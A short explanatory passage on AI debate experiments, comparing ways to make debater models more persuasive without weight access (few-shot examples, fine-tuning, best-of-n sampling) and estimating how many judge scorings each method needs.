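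Putting examples of past debates in the prompt also requires no access to weights and might take less compute than best-of-n, but it worked much less well than best-of-8 when Khan and colleagues tried it with Claude 2.1. Eight examples barely helped, and 32 made the model less persuasive than it was with none. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, using debates between people, and the model became somewhat more persuasive even though they had to shorten the stories to fit.

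If the judge's probabilities are also hidden, taking eight votes per draft would increase the number of scorings in a best-of-16 debate from 96 to 768, while a best-of-4 debate would need 192.
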